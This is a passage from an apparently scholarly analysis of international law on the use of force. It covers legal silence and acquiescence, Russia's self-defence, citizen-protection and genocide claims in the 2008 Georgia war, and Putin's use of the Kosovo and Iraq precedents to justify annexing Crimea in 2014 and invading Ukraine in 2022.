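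The administration did not claim self-defence, Council authorisation or a right of humanitarian intervention in any of these statements. A state's breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not by itself entitle another state to bomb it. The administration never published a justification under international law or said why it had not. It may have wanted to avoid creating a doctrine, as American lawyers had wanted to over Kosovo. It may equally have lacked a good argument, because Syria had not attacked the United States, which had never accepted humanitarian intervention as law.

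Again, others supplied a legal justification. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser at the State Department, argued that the strike on Shayrat was not illegal, drawing on conditions he had proposed for humanitarian intervention. In April 2018 Britain and France joined the United States in striking Syria after another chemical attack, and Britain published a legal position based on its own doctrine of humanitarian intervention. These strikes were similar enough to the one on Shayrat that a lawyer could use the British argument to justify the earlier strike too.

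### What silence can limit

Giving no legal reason for using force should protect the law fairly well, since an unexplained raid offers little evidence of opinio juris and gives other states no legal claim to accept. Many governments supported the 2017 US strike on Syria's Shayrat airbase, but they could approve of punishing a chemical attack without endorsing any rule about when states may do so.

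A state that avoids one legal basis but relies on another gets narrower protection than a state that gives no legal reason. In 1962 the United States did little to widen the right of self-defence, but it supported a wider power for regional organisations, which was the part Cleveland feared.

Citing a strike to make a rhetorical point requires much less than citing it as legal precedent. A foreign minister who wants to deflect blame can tell the United States "you bombed Shayrat", the Syrian airbase it struck in 2017, without knowing or caring about the legal basis for the strike. Refusing to admit an act may help for a time, because a rival that cites it must first establish who did it, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. This advantage shrinks as evidence comes out, and Israel gave it up in 2018 when it admitted bombing a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor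 in 2007.

Silence probably does even less to prevent a behavioural precedent, which depends on how the first act turned out. Israel's raid destroyed the reactor with few apparent repercussions for Israel. If silence helped to limit those repercussions, it made the raid a more attractive example to follow, even though it kept the raid from becoming a good legal precedent.

Giving no legal reason also has disadvantages. If a state does not say what conditions justified its use of force, such as an imminent attack or a vote by a regional body, a rival can describe the act as broadly as it likes. Allies also need legal reasons to defend the act. In 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked Kennedy for "the best legal case" so that his ambassador could defend the quarantine at the United Nations. Macmillan's own government lawyers doubted that it was lawful, and in one newspaper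 poll 36 per cent opposed the blockade.

A government that does not expect to explain itself may also choose its methods less carefully. Chayes told WGBH that the need for an OAS vote had favoured the quarantine over an air strike, because a government cannot ask a regional assembly to approve a surprise attack. Bauer doubts that the law restrained Kennedy this much. Meeker had less than a day to build a case for a blockade, and one of Kennedy's closest advisers wrote that the president would have gone ahead without OAS approval. Even Chayes thought the decision had several sufficient causes. The legal argument may only have strengthened advisers who already preferred the quarantine, but they would not have had that support if the government had not planned to give a legal reason.

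### When onlookers say nothing

Most uses of force draw no public response from most states. When the circumstances call for a protest, a state's silence can count as acceptance, which international lawyers call acquiescence. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 test for custom, failure to react "over time" to a practice may be evidence of opinio juris if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to the Commission's commentary, a state must have known of the practice, or the practice must have been so public that one can assume it knew. The state must also have had enough time and ability to respond. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice harms the silent state's own interests or rights.

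In *Quantum of Silence* (2019), Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum studied how lawyers use silence in arguments about force and concluded that there is "no quantum of silence that has clear doctrinal force". They say only some kinds of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, and lawyers should not presume them lightly. Their summary, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), lists operations for which scholars have nonetheless relied on silence, from Israel's raid at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976 to the coalition strikes on Islamic State in Syria from 2014. Scholars who do this usually argue for a wider right to use force.

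Treating silence as acceptance favours states that use force often, because they can cite each unanswered raid as further evidence that other states accept their position. This evidence is often poor, because a government that never saw a claim cannot have accepted it by failing to answer. Lewis and colleagues catalogued more than 400 letters in which states reported acts of self-defence to the Security Council between 1945 and 2018, and found that the UN does not appear to routinely notify its other members of such letters.

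Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, treats acquiescence, or acceptance through silence, as a legal presumption. A court often cannot know what a silent government thought, so in certain circumstances it presumes acceptance to reach a decision. Because this presumption favours one meaning of silence over all others, the law attaches strict conditions to it, and acquiescence remains an exception. Silence can also mean opposition, a possibility that Azaria says scholars have overlooked.

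Azaria's history of the subject includes an argument that left out those conditions. In 1950 Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, argued that the two leading maritime powers, Britain and the United States, had helped create new rights over the seabed by claiming them publicly without meeting protest. He thought states that disagreed had a duty to protest. Azaria objects that he ignored how much a silent state knew, and that smaller and weaker states would inevitably stay silent in most such cases. The question matters more now, because state silence came up in about a quarter of the Court's decisions in the 1950s and in more than four fifths of those between 2000 and 2019.

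Legal scholars define state silence somewhat differently. Azaria defines it as inaction against the background of another state's claim. By that definition, no state could acquiesce in a legal right that Israel never claimed in 2007, or that the United States never claimed in 2017. Lewis and colleagues also include silence in response to conduct that reflects a legal position, so one could argue that a strike implied a claim. That argument would be hard to make for the 2007 raid, because most governments did not know what Israel had hit until the following April, Israel had not admitted responsibility, and only Syria's own rights were directly affected.

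The stricter view seems better, because otherwise lawyers could substitute other states' silence for the legal belief that the acting government chose not to express. But enough scholars disagree that a government worried about an unexplained strike has some reason to object publicly, even if it has no legal argument to answer.

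## Russia's claims in the 2008 war with Georgia

When Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, its leaders said they were acting in self-defence, protecting Russian citizens and preventing genocide. Russia then recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as states. Much of the language in its justifications came from Western governments, including those whose arguments over Kosovo it had disputed for nine years.

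### The war and the inquiry

South Ossetia and Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and Russian peacekeepers had served in both since then. On the night of 7–8 August 2008, after weeks of clashes with South Ossetian militias, Georgian artillery shelled Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital, and Georgian troops entered the city. Russian forces drove them out within days and advanced into undisputed Georgian territory, taking up positions in Gori, Poti and other towns. Abkhaz forces, with Russian support, seized the upper Kodori Valley, the part of Abkhazia that Georgia still held. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France negotiated a ceasefire on 12 August. The war killed about 850 people and drove more than 100,000 from their homes. On 26 August Russia recognised both regions as independent.

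The European Union commissioned an inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini. Its report, *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (IIFFMCG, 2009), is usually called the Tagliavini report. The first volume gives the mission's own conclusions, and the second contains longer legal analysis by its experts, who sometimes went further. In *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, De Waal (2015) considered the work a useful baseline when many people were retelling the war in light of events in Ukraine.

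Tagliavini's team found that Georgia's attack on Tskhinvali was unlawful because, even if Georgia was answering fire on its villages, a night of shelling with rocket launchers and heavy artillery was neither necessary nor proportionate. Georgia said a Russian invasion was already under way. The team could not substantiate a large incursion before 8 August, but it found signs that volunteers and some Russian troops other than peacekeepers had arrived early. Allison's article *Russia resurgent?*, published soon after the war, notes that Georgia also released telephone intercepts suggesting part of a Russian armoured regiment had crossed the border by late on 7 August.

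### Defending the peacekeepers

Russia made its formal legal case in a one-page letter to the Security Council from its ambassador to the United Nations, Vitaly Churkin (*Letter dated 11 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative*, 2008). Churkin wrote that Georgia had killed about 1,500 civilians and attacked the Russian peacekeepers, leaving Russia "no choice but to use its inherent right to self-defence" under Article 51. He said Russia wanted only to protect the peacekeepers and Russian citizens and "to prevent future armed attacks against them". The letter does not mention Kosovo, Iraq or genocide.

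Allison thinks this argument resembles the American case for using force to protect peacekeepers. Russian leaders also made a much bolder comparison when they called 8 August "Russia's 9/11", likening an attack on a few hundred soldiers abroad to the killing of nearly 3,000 people in the United States.

Self-defence was still Russia's strongest claim. The peacekeepers were in South Ossetia lawfully under the 1992 Sochi agreement between Russia and Georgia, and they had a Russian commander. The mission's experts concluded that an attack on the peacekeepers' base would count as an armed attack on Russia. They also treated Russia's prompt letter to the Security Council as a sign that Russia believed its own claim. The International Court of Justice had similarly said in *Nicaragua* that failing to report might suggest a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

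Tagliavini's mission could not confirm that Georgia had attacked the Russian peacekeepers first. Georgia said its troops had only returned fire. Russia told the Security Council that twelve peacekeepers had died on the first day, but later told the mission that the first casualties were two dead and five wounded. The mission thought casualties were likely and concluded that, if Georgia had attacked the peacekeepers, Russia could lawfully defend them with proportionate force.

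The inquiry found that the naval deployment, the bombing of the Kodori Valley and the occupation of positions near Georgian towns in Russia's wider campaign were not "even remotely commensurate with the threat to Russian peacekeepers". Once Russian forces had gone that far, Georgia was acting in lawful self-defence. Russia told the inquiry that it had sent extra troops to Abkhazia because Georgia was planning to attack there next, but conceded that Georgia never had. The experts replied that no state may defend itself against an attack that its enemy might have planned but never carried out.

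Russian officials offered two other versions of the defensive argument. They called the invasion a reinforced peacekeeping operation "coercing Georgia to peace", although the Sochi Agreement gave Russia no power to enforce peace this way. The experts added that a state cannot be both a neutral peacekeeper and a party to the fighting. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that Russia had helped South Ossetia "to repel aggression". The experts accepted that South Ossetia could defend itself, but not that a separatist authority could invite a foreign army to fight the state it was leaving.

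### Protecting citizens by giving out passports

On the first day of the war, Medvedev said in his *Statement on the Situation in South Ossetia* (2008) that as president he had a duty "to protect the lives and dignity of Russian citizens wherever they may be". Lavrov told the BBC the next day that Russia's constitution and laws made it "absolutely unavoidable to us to exercise responsibility to protect".

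Other states, notably Western ones, had made similar claims for decades. The experts cite interventions in the Congo, Grenada and Panama, where most governments that reacted disapproved, and Israel's rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976, which most did not condemn. In January 2009 Lavrov himself raised a British example, saying that Russia had protected its citizens "directly on the borders of Russia, not in the Falkland Islands", according to a post on Opinio Juris by Christopher Borgen, an American international lawyer. The comparison is loose, because in 1982 Britain was responding to Argentina's invasion of territory that Britain governed.

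Most of the people Russia said it was protecting had become its citizens only recently. A law of 2002 simplified applications for Russian citizenship, and thousands of people in South Ossetia and Abkhazia applied. By 2008 the vast majority of the population in both regions held Russian passports. Tagliavini's team held that other states must recognise such citizenship only if the person has a real connection with the new country, such as family or long residence, and the home country consents. Georgia did not consent and did not allow dual citizenship. Most of the new passport holders were therefore still Georgians in international law. (The demand for consent is strict, since many countries give passports to the descendants of emigrants without asking anyone.)

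The passports weaken Russia's claim even if each holder wanted one. A state can easily create a reason to invade a neighbouring country, well in advance, by giving citizenship to people there. The experts called it "abusive" for Russia to rely on a need for protection that its own policy had produced. Another Opinio Juris post, *International Law, Power Politics, and Russian Intervention in Georgia* (2008), published on the second day of the war, called the passports a "fig-leaf".

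Russia's claim would probably have failed even if all the passport holders had been lifelong Russian citizens. The mission found no customary right to use force to protect nationals abroad. Any such right would cover only a brief operation to rescue and evacuate people. Lavrov argued in January 2009 that the protection of citizens was a ground for self-defence under the Charter. The experts discuss the best-known support for that view, which comes from the Italian lawyer Antonio Cassese. He would allow such force only if nationals were in extreme danger and there was no peaceful alternative, and he would require withdrawal as soon as they were safe. Russia evacuated nobody from Gori or Poti, and it stayed in South Ossetia.

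### Genocide and the example of Saddam Hussein

Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, returned from the North Caucasus on 10 August and spoke of "elements of a kind of genocide against the Ossetian people". Allison links this charge, and Russian talk of a humanitarian disaster, to the reasons Western governments had given for intervening in the Balkans. Lavrov's phrase "responsibility to protect" came from the 2005 UN summit, where governments agreed that each state must protect its own population from atrocities and that others might act through the Security Council if it failed. He applied it to Russian citizens in another country, without the Council's approval, and cited the Russian constitution as his authority.

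Russian officials first said that about 2,000 civilians had died in South Ossetia, but later reduced the figure to 162. The mission found that neither the law nor the facts supported the charge of genocide, which requires a specific intent to destroy a group. It did find evidence of ethnic cleansing of Georgians by South Ossetian forces or irregulars. Human Rights Watch's *Up In Flames*, based on more than 460 interviews, describes a deliberate and systematic campaign by South Ossetian forces to destroy certain ethnic Georgian villages.

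Putin's comparison with Iraq concerned the punishment of leaders. *Putin Saakashvili compared with Saddam* (2008) reports his complaint that Saddam Hussein had to be hanged for destroying several Shiite villages, while the West protected Georgian leaders who had wiped out Ossetian ones. He also objected to the United States flying Georgian soldiers home from Iraq to the war. In private he apparently went further, as an adviser to Sarkozy recalled in The Moscow Times' *Putin Likens Saakashvili to Hussein*, threatening to hang Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, and asking why he shouldn't, since the Americans had hanged Saddam. In these remarks Putin accused the West of a double standard but gave no legal basis for invading Georgia.

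### Whether an objector can use the argument it rejected

Russia never expressly claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, but Tagliavini's team considered whether one could have justified the war. The team doubted that the right exists, except perhaps in very limited circumstances. It also noted that, among the major powers, Russia in particular had "consistently and persistently objected" to any attempt to justify NATO's Kosovo campaign as humanitarian intervention. The team concluded that Russia "can therefore not rely on this putative title" to justify its own intervention in Georgia. By calling the title "putative", the team held Russia to its earlier position without conceding that NATO had been right.

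The experts went further and wrote that Russia was "estopped" from using the argument. Estoppel is a legal bar against going back on a position, usually because someone else has relied on it to their detriment. It is hard to see who had relied on Russia's objections in that way, since NATO bombed Yugoslavia despite them. The first volume omits the term, and its version is easier to defend as a demand for consistency.

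A government can change its mind about the law, and customary law would rarely change if none did. But Russia did not announce in 2008 that it now accepted the British and Belgian case for the Kosovo war. Doing so would have made its claims about the war in Georgia more consistent, though it would also have meant telling Serbia, its ally, that the bombing had been lawful. According to *The ‘Kosovo Precedent’* (Ingimundarson, 2022), Russia still calls the Kosovo war a breach of international law while using it to justify its own interventions.

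The objection works only against states that protested. A government that had said nothing about Kosovo could use NATO's argument without contradicting itself, so a state that hopes to imitate a rival later has some reason not to condemn that rival now. The mission's finding also does not help Britain, which had claimed the right itself. Britain had to answer Russia on the facts, by arguing that there was no catastrophe on the scale Russia alleged and that Russia had not exhausted other means.

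Tagliavini's team also rejected the claim because Russia was Georgia's neighbour and had important interests of its own in the region. The team thought humanitarian intervention was "not recognised at all" in such a situation. The experts supported a similar statement with a 1994 European Parliament resolution. The condition makes sense as a guard against abuse, but it would also exclude the Indian, Tanzanian and Vietnamese wars that Belgium had cited as precedents for bombing Yugoslavia, because all three were between neighbours.

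### Recognising Abkhazia and South Ossetia

Russia had long opposed secession without the parent state's consent. It had argued against Kosovo's independence by pointing out that the Soviet and Yugoslav systems gave any right to secede only to republics, not to the autonomous units inside them. Abkhazia and South Ossetia had both been autonomous units, so Russia had to drop that argument to recognise them.

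On 26 August, Medvedev (2008) announced in *Statement by President of Russia Dmitry Medvedev* that Russia would recognise Abkhazia and South Ossetia. He said that Saakashvili had "opted for genocide", so the two peoples now had the right to decide their own future. He cited the UN Charter, a 1970 General Assembly declaration and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security. He mentioned Kosovo once, to show that Russia had kept urging negotiations even after Kosovo declared independence. He made the comparison more directly to the BBC, saying that Russia felt obliged to recognise the two regions as other countries had recognised Kosovo. The next day, Medvedev (2008) argued in the *Financial Times* that nobody could now tell the Abkhaz and Ossetians that what was good for the Kosovo Albanians was not good for them.

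Russia also copied the Western disclaimer that Kosovo was unique. According to Ingimundarson, Russia argued that if Kosovo was unique, so were South Ossetia and Abkhazia, whose peoples had supposedly faced ethnic cleansing and genocide for seventeen years. Vaughan Lowe had warned in 2000 of this kind of imitation.

The mission rejected the legal case for recognition. It found no right to secede outside colonial rule and apartheid. Some lawyers would make an exception for extreme cases such as genocide, but the mission noted that this view was not generally accepted and that no genocide had occurred. It also held that when a federation breaks up, only its constituent republics become states. The mission again used Russia's statements on Kosovo as evidence against it, and concluded that the recognitions unlawfully interfered in Georgia's sovereignty. Its reasoning is awkward for most EU governments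 too, since they had recognised Kosovo, which had been a province of a Yugoslav republic.

In *Statement on the Situation in Georgia*, Bush (2008) answered the charge of inconsistency by objecting that Russia had voted for many of the Security Council resolutions it was now contradicting. By 2022 only Venezuela, Syria, Nicaragua and Nauru had joined Russia in recognising Abkhazia and South Ossetia, far fewer states than had recognised Kosovo.

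Russia's earlier warnings may have influenced Georgia before the war. In 2006 Georgia set up rival administrations for Abkhazia and South Ossetia, loyal to its own government. The EU's fact-finding mission thought one motive may have been to make it harder for Russia to recognise the regions if Western states recognised Kosovo. If so, Georgia was responding to a precedent that had not yet been set. The new administrations also made the dispute worse.

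### Why Russia borrowed Western arguments

Allison thinks the claims were mostly cover for strategic aims. He accuses Russia of "picking and mixing its legal arguments" and points to its preparations: Russian railway troops repaired 54 kilometres of track in Abkhazia in June and July 2008, and troops practised helping the peacekeepers in exercises at the end of July. These preparations are suggestive but not conclusive, because Russia might also have made them if it expected a war but did not want one. Allison also notes that Russia showed little concern for civilians who really were Russian citizens when it attacked Grozny, the Chechen capital, in 1999. Ó Tuathail (2008), a political geographer, similarly says Kosovo created precedents available for "opportunistic localization".

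*The Legal Case for Russian Intervention in Georgia* (Petro 2009) argues that the legal arguments cannot fully explain the intervention but reveal much about the setting in which governments make such decisions. The evidence that Russia was sincere is stronger for its self-defence claim than for its genocide claim. Russia promptly claimed self-defence in a formal letter, and the claim was plausible for the first hours of fighting. It made the genocide charge mainly in speeches and interviews, and less often once estimates of the death toll fell. The letter also largely omits the language Russia borrowed from the West, so Russia seems to have used Kosovo in 2008 more as a rhetorical precedent than to establish a legal one.

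Russia may also have sincerely believed in a different set of rules. Borgen describes its legal language as a "revisionist view of international law", with spheres of influence and broad rights to intervene in the former Soviet Union. Allison's later article, *The Russian case for military intervention in Georgia* (2009), raises the possibility that Russia was contesting norms it regarded as Western creations. *Russian strategic narratives on R2P in the near abroad* cites Allison's idea that Russia believes in one order for its region and another for the world, but offers the simpler explanation that Russia defended sovereignty where that protected Serbia, and self-determination where that brought Russia influence or territory. Kosovo and Georgia can't show whether Russia acted from belief or interest, because in both cases the principle it invoked also served its interests.

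During the war, a Greek diplomat offered another interpretation, saying that Russia wanted to serve up a copy of what the West had done to Serbia, "but of course it's a ghastly parody". Putin's remark about Saddam supports the idea that he meant to expose Western inconsistency, because it did nothing else for Russia's case. Erna Burai develops the comparison in *Parody as Norm Contestation* (2015), using parody in the literary sense of an imitation that changes how people understand the original. Her argument does not depend on Russia having been joking or insincere, because she examines how Russia's imitation affected the norms themselves.

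Burai found that many Western commentators tried to expose Russia's hypocrisy by pointing to its earlier positions or to the gap between its words and its conduct. But they also ended up explaining why NATO had intervened in Kosovo, why the intervention was defensible and what had made Kosovo's independence legitimate. The disclaimers had let Western governments avoid stating general conditions, but to show that Georgia was different, those governments' defenders now had to say which conditions Kosovo had met.

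## Kosovo and Iraq in Russia's case for Crimea

When Russia annexed Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula on the Black Sea, in March 2014, Vladimir Putin used Kosovo as a legal argument, quoting the International Court of Justice and the American government. He also mentioned the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the United States and its allies to show that the governments criticising Russia had ignored international law themselves. He did not claim that the invasion gave Russia any rights.

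### The speech of 18 March 2014

Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv in late February 2014 after months of protests, and parliament voted to remove him. On 27 February armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea, an autonomous republic within Ukraine where Russia's Black Sea Fleet had its main base. On 11 March the Crimean parliament declared independence, subject to a referendum, and cited the International Court's opinion on Kosovo. In the referendum five days later, voters could choose to join Russia or to restore Crimea's 1992 constitution, which would have kept it in Ukraine with more autonomy, but they could not choose to keep its existing status.

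In his *Address by President of the Russian Federation* on 18 March, Putin asked parliament to admit Crimea and the port city of Sevastopol to Russia. He put turnout in the Crimean referendum at more than 82 per cent and support for joining Russia at more than 96 per cent.

Putin began his legal argument by saying that Western governments had created the "Kosovo precedent" with "their own hands" when they agreed that Kosovo could separate from Serbia without permission from the central authorities. He then claimed the support of the International Court of Justice, quoting its advisory opinion of 22 July 2010, in which the judges found no general ban on declarations of independence in Security Council practice or in general international law. He also cited a written statement that the United States had sent the Court on 17 April 2009, in which its lawyers conceded that declarations of independence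 often break domestic law but denied that this makes them breaches of international law. He concluded that the people of Crimea had followed these "instructions", and asked why they could not do what Kosovo's Albanians had been allowed to do.

The quotations are close enough to the originals, but both concern declarations of independence. Putin's case also required Crimea to have a right to leave Ukraine, Russia to have a right to take it, and Russian troops to have done nothing unlawful in the meantime.

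Putin's second example was Ukraine itself, which he said had left the Soviet Union in the same way, "almost word for word". But Ukraine had been a constituent republic of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet constitution gave those republics a right to secede. Crimea was an autonomous unit inside a republic, and Russia had insisted on that distinction in the case of Kosovo.

### What the Court decided

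In October 2008, on Serbia's proposal, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration of independence by Kosovo's provisional institutions was in accordance with international law. The Court's advisory opinions do not bind states.

Russia voted to request an opinion from the International Court of Justice on Kosovo's declaration of independence, and the United States opposed the request. An American delegate asked other governments to consider what would follow if separatists "were to seize upon language" in the Court's opinion to support their own claims. Russia included this warning in a footnote to its written statement to the Court (Russian Federation, 2009). In 2014, the Crimean parliament cited the Court's opinion in its own declaration of independence.

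The International Court of Justice held, by ten votes to four, that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. It found that many groups had declared independence over the past three centuries, with and without success, and that states had not developed a rule against doing so. Serbia's supporters relied on the principle of territorial integrity, but the Court held that this principle governs relations between states and so did not forbid a declaration by people within a state. The Court also found that the Security Council had not forbidden the declaration in Resolution 1244, which had put Kosovo under UN administration.

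The Court described the question as narrow and answered it narrowly. It had not been asked whether Kosovo had become a state or whether other governments had been entitled to recognise it, and it addressed neither issue. It also declined to decide whether part of a state ever has a right to break away. The judges pointed out that an act may break no rule and still not be the exercise of a right. For example, international law does not forbid a town council to declare its town a sovereign country, but the declaration would not oblige the national government to withdraw its police, let alone entitle a neighbouring country to send in soldiers.

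The Russian government understood in 2010 that the Court's ruling on Kosovo was limited. The Moscow Times' *Russia Slams Kosovo Ruling* quotes its foreign ministry as saying it was "essential" that the Court had assessed only the declaration, not the broader question of whether Kosovo had a right to secede. Putin left out that limit when he cited the ruling in 2014.

### What Russia had told the Court

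Russia's own written statement is dated 16 April 2009, a day before the American one that Putin quoted. In it, Russia argued that Kosovo's declaration violated both Resolution 1244 and general international law, because its purpose was to separate part of Serbia's territory. Russia accepted that a people might have a right to secede, but only in "truly extreme circumstances", such as an outright armed attack by the parent state that threatened the people's existence. Otherwise, it argued, a people should exercise self-determination inside the existing state, through autonomy or something like it. Russia also listed points on which it thought states and scholars agreed, including that a people must choose freely, "without outside interference".

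Crimea fails this test on both counts. Ukraine had not attacked the Crimeans, and Russian troops were all over the peninsula when they voted.

In 2014 Russia could fairly have cited the International Court of Justice's opinion on Kosovo to defend Crimea's declaration of independence, even though the Court had rejected Russia's own view of such declarations. A government that loses an argument in court may reasonably rely on the result afterwards. But the Court did not decide when a people may secede, so its opinion gave Russia no reason to abandon its own test for secession.

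### Declarations backed by force

The Court's reasoning about declarations of independence that depend on unlawful force bears directly on Crimea. The Security Council had condemned several declarations, including those of Southern Rhodesia in 1965, Northern Cyprus in 1983 and Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb entity, in 1992. Some governments argued that these cases revealed a general ban on unilateral declarations. The Court disagreed, saying that the declarations were illegal because of their connection with "the unlawful use of force" or other very serious violations, not because they were unilateral. It inferred no general ban from the Council's practice, since the Council had condemned only such exceptional cases.

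Putin quoted that inference first but omitted the reason for it in the same paragraph. The passage also contains an answer to his 2008 question about why Europeans did not recognise Northern Cyprus. The American statement included a similar reservation. Five pages after the lines Putin used, it had a separate section on declarations combined with acts that themselves violate international law, with Southern Rhodesia as the example.

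Russia's case therefore depended on whether it had used force unlawfully. Putin said Russian forces "never entered Crimea" because they were there already, under an agreement with Ukraine. He admitted sending reinforcements but said the total stayed below the agreed limit of 25,000. He also said he could not recall any intervention in history "without a single shot being fired".

These answers are weak. Ukraine's agreement to host Russia's fleet did not permit Russian troops to surround Ukrainian barracks, however few troops took part. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression expressly includes using troops stationed abroad in breach of the terms of their stay. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also forbids the threat of force, so a government can violate it without firing a shot. In the speech, Putin credited "local self-defence units", but a month later he acknowledged on television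 that Russian servicemen had stood behind them.

NATO's bombing in 1999 made Kosovo's separation from Serbia possible, and many states thought the bombing unlawful. If any link to an unlawful war is enough to taint a declaration of independence, Kosovo's was tainted too. The International Court of Justice said only that the Security Council had never taken that position on Kosovo. This is weak evidence that Kosovo's declaration was untainted, because the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed any such finding, just as Russia, on 15 March 2014, vetoed a draft resolution on the Crimean referendum that thirteen of the Council's fifteen members supported.

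The two cases differ more clearly in what happened between the use of force and the declaration of independence. Kosovo declared independence almost nine years after NATO used force. In that time the UN Security Council itself took charge of the province, and it had authorised the NATO-led troops who were there in 2008. Crimea's parliament declared independence twelve days after armed men took it over.

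### Abuses, delay and annexation

Western governments had also distinguished Kosovo by the violence its people had suffered. Putin ridiculed this argument. He asked whether casualties were "a legal argument", said the Court had not mentioned them, and added that by this logic "we have to make sure every conflict leads to human losses". He had a point, since the Court's opinion did not depend on past abuses, but the Court was not deciding whether Kosovo had a right to secede. That question is hard to answer without considering abuses, and Russia itself considered them when it addressed the question in 2009.

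It would be perverse to make people wait for a massacre before they may secede. Putin could have built a better argument on that point, but he would have needed evidence that a massacre was likely. He cited threats of repression and a draft language law that, by his own account, Kyiv had already set aside.

The delay before Kosovo declared independence both helps and harms its case. It allowed time for UN administration and long negotiations, so supporters could say they had tried the alternatives. But by 2008 Milošević had been out of power for more than seven years and nobody was expelling Albanians, which weakens the argument that secession was an emergency remedy. Russia found it "striking" that nobody argued Serbia had forfeited its right to govern Kosovo until several years after the war. Crimea can claim neither a current emergency nor a failed search for alternatives. Only nineteen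 days passed between the seizure of its parliament and the treaty joining it to Russia.

The UN was deeply involved in Kosovo but never approved its independence. Its envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, concluded in 2007 that independence under international supervision was the only workable option, and the Secretary-General supported him. But Serbia rejected the plan and the Security Council never endorsed it, as Russia told the Court. The UN had no such role in Crimea. When an envoy, Robert Serry, visited in early March 2014, armed men threatened him and he left.

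The clearest difference between Kosovo and Crimea is that Russia annexed Crimea. Ahtisaari's plan forbade Kosovo to unite with any other country, and no NATO member took any of Serbia's territory. Russia recognised Crimea as an independent state on 17 March and signed the treaty absorbing it the next day. In Georgia, it had recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia without annexing them. The ban on acquiring territory by force applies whether or not the territory had a right to secede, so even a lawyer who thought Crimea had a right to leave Ukraine could call the annexation illegal.

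In the same speech, Putin weakened Russia's historical claim to Crimea. He recalled that he had agreed in the early 2000s to settle the border with Ukraine, and that in doing so Russia had admitted "de facto and de jure that Crimea was Ukrainian territory".

### Why Russia cited Iraq

The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 without a new Security Council resolution. They argued that resolutions dating back to Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990 still authorised force, because Iraq had broken the disarmament terms that ended the Gulf War. Russia, France and many international lawyers disagreed. The invaders had said that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

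Putin mentioned Iraq later in the speech than Kosovo, after finishing his legal argument. He had already remarked that it was good of his critics to remember that international law existed, "better late than never". He then accused the United States and its partners of preferring "the rule of the gun" to international law. He described the 1999 bombing of Belgrade, mentioned Afghanistan and Iraq, and accused the West of exceeding the Security Council's resolution on Libya, where NATO had bombed government forces in 2011.

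Putin's legal argument from Kosovo required its secession to be lawful, at least in the eyes of the governments he was addressing, whereas his argument from Iraq required the invasion to be unlawful. He could not claim a right to do what the Americans had done in Iraq without giving up his complaint about it, and he did not try. He was answering an accusation with another accusation, a reply known as tu quoque. A listener could agree with all his criticism of the Iraq invasion and still think that Russia had no right to Crimea.

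Putin treated the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia as a crime and Kosovo's 2008 secession as a model. This is not contradictory in itself, because the war and the declaration were separate acts, but Russia's official position was that both had been illegal. The most charitable interpretation is that he was arguing from his opponents' premises, and meant that governments that had recognised Kosovo could not object to Crimea, whatever Russia thought of Kosovo. This argument would work only against those governments, and Ukraine, the country losing the territory, had not recognised Kosovo.

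### Obama's reply

Barack Obama answered both comparisons in Brussels on 26 March. In *Remarks by the President in Address to European Youth*, he said that NATO intervened only after the people of Kosovo "were systematically brutalized and killed for years". He added that Kosovo left Serbia only after a referendum organised "in careful cooperation with the United Nations" and with Kosovo's neighbours, and that nothing in Crimea "even came close".

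No such referendum took place. Members of Kosovo's assembly voted for the 2008 declaration and signed it. The mistake somewhat weakened Obama's argument, because Crimea had held a referendum, however flawed, and he had just implied that a popular vote helped make Kosovo's independence legitimate. He also said Russia's argument was about the West "interfering in the affairs of a smaller country", but Putin had mainly argued about secession without consent. As a result, Obama never mentioned the Court's opinion or explained how little it had decided.

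On Iraq, Obama recalled that he had opposed the war, and said that even there America had "sought to work within the international system". He added that it had not annexed Iraq or taken its resources, and that it had ended the war and left behind a sovereign state. He was right about annexation, which is a real difference from Crimea. But his claim about the international system was evasive, since the United States had sought the Security Council's approval for the invasion, failed to get it and invaded anyway. Obama did not claim that the invasion had been lawful. That was probably wise, but it meant that he did not rebut Putin's accusation and disputed only how much it excused.

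### From Crimea to the invasion of 2022

Separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk, the two regions of eastern Ukraine that make up the Donbas, declared "people's republics" in spring 2014 and fought the Ukrainian army with Russian support. Russia recognised the republics on 21 February 2022. On 24 February, Putin announced a "special military operation", and Russian forces invaded Ukraine from several directions.

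Putin's speech on the morning of 24 February 2022 reversed the order of his 2014 speech, putting the accusations before the legal claim. He listed the bombing of Belgrade, then Iraq, Libya and Syria. He dwelt on Iraq, recalling how an American secretary of state had held up a vial at the Security Council as evidence of weapons that turned out not to exist. The legal claim came near the end, in a single sentence citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and treaties of mutual assistance with the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk republics.

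Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Vasily Nebenzya, then sent the Secretary-General the report that Article 51 requires, a short covering letter with the speech attached. Churkin's 2008 letter about Georgia had left out Kosovo and Iraq, but attaching the speech put Russia's grievances about both into the Security Council's records along with its legal claim.

Russia's self-defence claim had two versions. Putin said that Ukraine and NATO would become a mortal danger to Russia, but such a danger is not an armed attack. He also said that Russia was defending the republics of Donetsk and Luhansk. Under *Nicaragua*, this is allowed only at the request of a state that has been attacked, so the two republics first had to be states. Russia cited Kosovo for a new purpose, to argue that they were.

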